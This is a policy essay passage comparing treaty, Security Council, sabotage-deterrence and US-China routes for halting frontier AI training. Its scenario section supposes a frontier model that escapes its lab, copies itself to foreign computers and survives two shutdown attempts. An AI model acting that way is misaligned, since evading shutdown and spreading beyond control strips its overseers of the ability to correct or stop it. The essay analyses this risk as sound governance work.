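MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP from the start, without requiring a warning sign first. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored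 facilities. The largest cluster allowed outside those facilities would take about two years at full speed to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, since better methods would make the computing limits useless.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Either government could veto decisions by the council's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The two governments could also amend the agreement for every other party.

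MIRI's proposal therefore avoids the Security Council's five vetoes but gives the United States and China a new veto each. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a small group can respond faster, which is probably right. But these two governments would have the most to hide. A surprise inspection needs consensus, so either government could refuse one on its own territory. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement.

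The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments everything the technical body learns and leaving each free to check on the other with its own intelligence services. A government could therefore find out that its rival was cheating, even though it could not get an official ruling. It could then leave with 12 months' notice, but the agreement would require it to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first, which no great power is likely to do when leaving a treaty it no longer trusts.

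A separate draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets the same computing limits as MIRI's agreement but would create an executive council modelled on the Security Council, without the veto. Five of the 15 seats would go to the Security Council's permanent members and ten to elected states. Most decisions, including surprise inspections, would need only a majority. If all 15 members voted, eight could send inspectors into an American data centre over American objections. Smaller states would have much more say than under MIRI's agreement, and no single state could paralyse the system, but Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to sign.

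Both drafts contain nearly the same clause on the use of force. *Article XII* of If Anyone Builds It cites the right of self-defence under the UN Charter and adds that the danger may require states to strike first. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A party with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build one could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. The party would have to keep the attack proportionate, explain its reasons in public and stop once the danger had passed.

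The clause lists an appeal to the Security Council, along with sanctions and visa bans, among the steps that would normally come before force. The attacker would not need the Council's permission, and in an emergency it could skip the appeal. Parties also promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. That promise might keep one strike from turning into a war between parties, but it could not make an attack on a state outside the treaty lawful, because that state never agreed to it and states' duties under the Charter prevail over their other agreements. The attacker would be left with the argument Israel made after bombing Osirak, which the Council unanimously rejected.

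### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They doubt that governments would keep a promise to stop, because armed forces want the same abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. They argue that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that without a threat of force, some states would break the treaty.

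"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a different kind of restraint is already emerging. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, or seemed likely to lose control of a system, its rivals would disable the project rather than wait. Each state knows this, which should deter it from going that far. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

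Rivals would begin by spying on a project and might then secretly corrupt its training. If that failed, they could openly attack the power or cooling of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres themselves. To reduce the risk of a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection that nobody destroys an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

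Sabotage needs no vote, so no permanent member could veto it, but it is a poor substitute for a halt. Companies could keep training up to the level that provoked an attack, and each rival state would set that level for itself. Deterrence is also weakest against accidents, because a laboratory that trusts its safeguards does not believe it is taking the risk others want to deter. Once a model has copied itself to other computers, destroying the original data centre achieves little.

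Hendrycks and colleagues are closer to MIRI than their criticism of moratoria suggests. Both groups want governments to track chips, inspect data centres and keep force in reserve. MIRI's draft is also meant to answer the complaint about verification, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that governments can trace. The two groups still disagree about whether a written limit adds anything when states already fear attack. It probably does, because deterrence works only if each side knows what will provoke the other, and a treaty would spell that out.

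### Talks already under way

The United States and China announced their incident channel after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House used the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI". The two names may mean the same thing, but officials will still need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report.

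In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. He said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

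*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the American and Chinese governments should get used to talking before an emergency. Experience supports this. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The channel doesn't oblige either country to stop anything, but it resembles an early stage of the path that Scher and colleagues describe, which starts with secure lines between senior officials, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and later negotiated limits. The two presidents may not want to go that far. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said during the visit that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

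Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged governments to agree that people must always control AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

All five permanent members belong to the G20, as do India, Japan and South Korea, so it includes most of the governments that would need to agree. But the G20 works by consensus, so more governments could block a text than in the Council, and its declarations are not binding. The compact would not halt AI development. It might be most useful for settling what counts as an incident and who must report it, since every kind of trigger would need those rules.

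### One loss of control, five routes

Suppose a laboratory in California loses control of a frontier model. The model has copied itself to computers in other countries, and two attempts to shut it down have failed. The American testing institute certifies the loss of control, and its British and Japanese counterparts agree. Governments must decide whether to stop frontier training everywhere until somebody understands what went wrong. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on the Council's record and the terms of the drafts.

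| Route | Who can block it | Likely delay | Who is bound | Who enforces it | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh determination and order | Any permanent member, or any seven Council members that withhold their yes votes | Days for the finding, then weeks or months for the order | All UN members | National governments, overseen by a Council committee | A new resolution, or an expiry date |
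| Resolution modelled on 1540 | The same governments | Months to adopt, years to put into national law | All UN members, perhaps with an exemption for licensed companies | National governments, through their own laws | A new resolution |
| Snapback agreed in advance | Any permanent member when the Council creates it, but none alone after a valid notice | The notice period, which was 30 days for Iran | All UN members | Governments that accept the notice as valid | A new resolution, unless the clause sets an end |
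| Treaty with its own trigger | Whoever controls the trigger | Hours or days | Parties only | The parties, through inspections and chip bans | A safety test in the treaty, or withdrawal |
| Two-state deal | The United States or China | Days, if both are willing | Those two states | Each government over its own companies | Joint agreement, or one side leaving |

With a *fresh determination*, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the United States. It would have more reason to support a worldwide hunt for the copies than to stop American companies that had not lost control of anything, so the Council would probably pass a resolution quickly but leave out a halt. Even a willing Council would need time to agree on a computing limit, exemptions and inspections. The Council was able to impose an embargo on Iraq in four days partly because everyone already knew what a trade embargo was.

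A *resolution modelled on 1540* would suit American diplomats better, because it would treat unsafe training as a general danger and not single out the United States. But it would work too slowly, and an exemption for licensed activity, like the one in resolution 1540, might cover the laboratory that had failed. It would be more useful after the emergency, for example to require every state to license large data centres and report incidents.

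*Snapback* would need a halt that the Council had already written and suspended. After the certificate, one of the governments named in the clause would give notice, and an American veto could not stop the halt.

That is also why the permanent members would hesitate to create such a clause. The snapback they accepted in 2015 applied to Iran, whereas this one would apply to them. The United States and China might each accept it because it would restrain the other just as firmly, and they would probably insist on certificates from several institutes before anyone could give notice. Thirty days would be too long while a model was spreading, but drafters could choose three. If the United States called the notice invalid, as Russia does with the one on Iran, nobody could force it to comply.

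A *treaty with its own trigger* would probably be fastest. Under Scholefield and colleagues' proposal, with the added clause for a general halt, the certificate would start the halt without a further vote. Under MIRI's agreement, the largest training runs would already be illegal, so the head of the technical body could lower the permitted limit the same day. The host government remains a weak point, because the scenario assumes that the American institute tells the truth. If the institute said nothing, foreign institutes might lack the access to certify anything until the copies appeared in their own countries.

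In a *two-state deal*, the two presidents could use the new channel within hours and tell their companies to stop while officials worked out the details. Beijing would ask why Chinese companies should stop because an American one had failed, and might suspect the escape was staged. The best answer is that Chinese developers use similar methods and could have the same accident. Neither side could check the other's data centres properly in the first few weeks, so the deal would depend on spying and on each government's fear of what had happened. Other countries could carry on training, but if MIRI's estimate is right, the two governments would have a couple of years to bring them into the deal.

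If the laboratory were in London or Paris, the host government would be less likely to veto a finding of a threat to the peace. But a worldwide halt would still cost American and Chinese companies the most, and either government could veto it.

### A treaty first, then the Council

A mixed design would use both a treaty and the Council. The treaty, which would include the United States and China, would start the halt among its parties as soon as its trigger was met. The Council would then determine that the loss of control was a threat to the peace, and order all other states to observe the same limit and stop supplying chips to anyone who ignored it. Nuclear rules developed in roughly this way. A treaty bound the states that joined it, and a Council resolution later imposed duties on all states. Scher and colleagues note that the body overseeing the chemical weapons treaty can take serious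 cases to the Council, and suggest that the executive council they propose might do the same.

This solves the worst problem with the Council route, because the United States and China would have a reason to vote yes. They would already be observing the halt, so a resolution would cost their companies nothing more and would stop foreign competitors from overtaking them. Delay would also matter less. The leading developers would have stopped, so the Council could take months over the text without giving outsiders time to catch up.

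Russia, France or Britain could still veto the resolution, and Russia is the most likely to demand something in return. But a veto would not end the halt, because the parties could keep their chip ban and the General Assembly could recommend that other states respect it. If the whole halt depended on one Council order, a single veto would block it entirely.

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, would choose a limit and then ask the Council to impose it on everyone else. Other countries would have a legitimate complaint, and a stronger one than in 2004, when resolution 1540 at least let each state write its own laws. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries that join security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That might win over many governments, but some would also want a say in setting the limit. Giving them one would make the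 treaty more like the second draft, which has elected seats and majority votes, and the United States and China would be less willing to sign it.

The mixed design also depends on a treaty that does not exist, so the Council would not yet have an agreed halt to extend. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty they propose.

If the treaty comes about, its drafters and the Council would have to coordinate how the halt ends. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until researchers had a several-year record of solving safety problems and broadly agreed on methods for controlling superintelligence. Once the parties decided this had happened, they could resume training, but a Council order with no end date would continue to bind everyone else, and any permanent member could veto its repeal. The United States and China could then go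 back to building frontier AI while international law still forbade Brazil or India to do so. The resolution should therefore lapse automatically when the treaty's halt ends.
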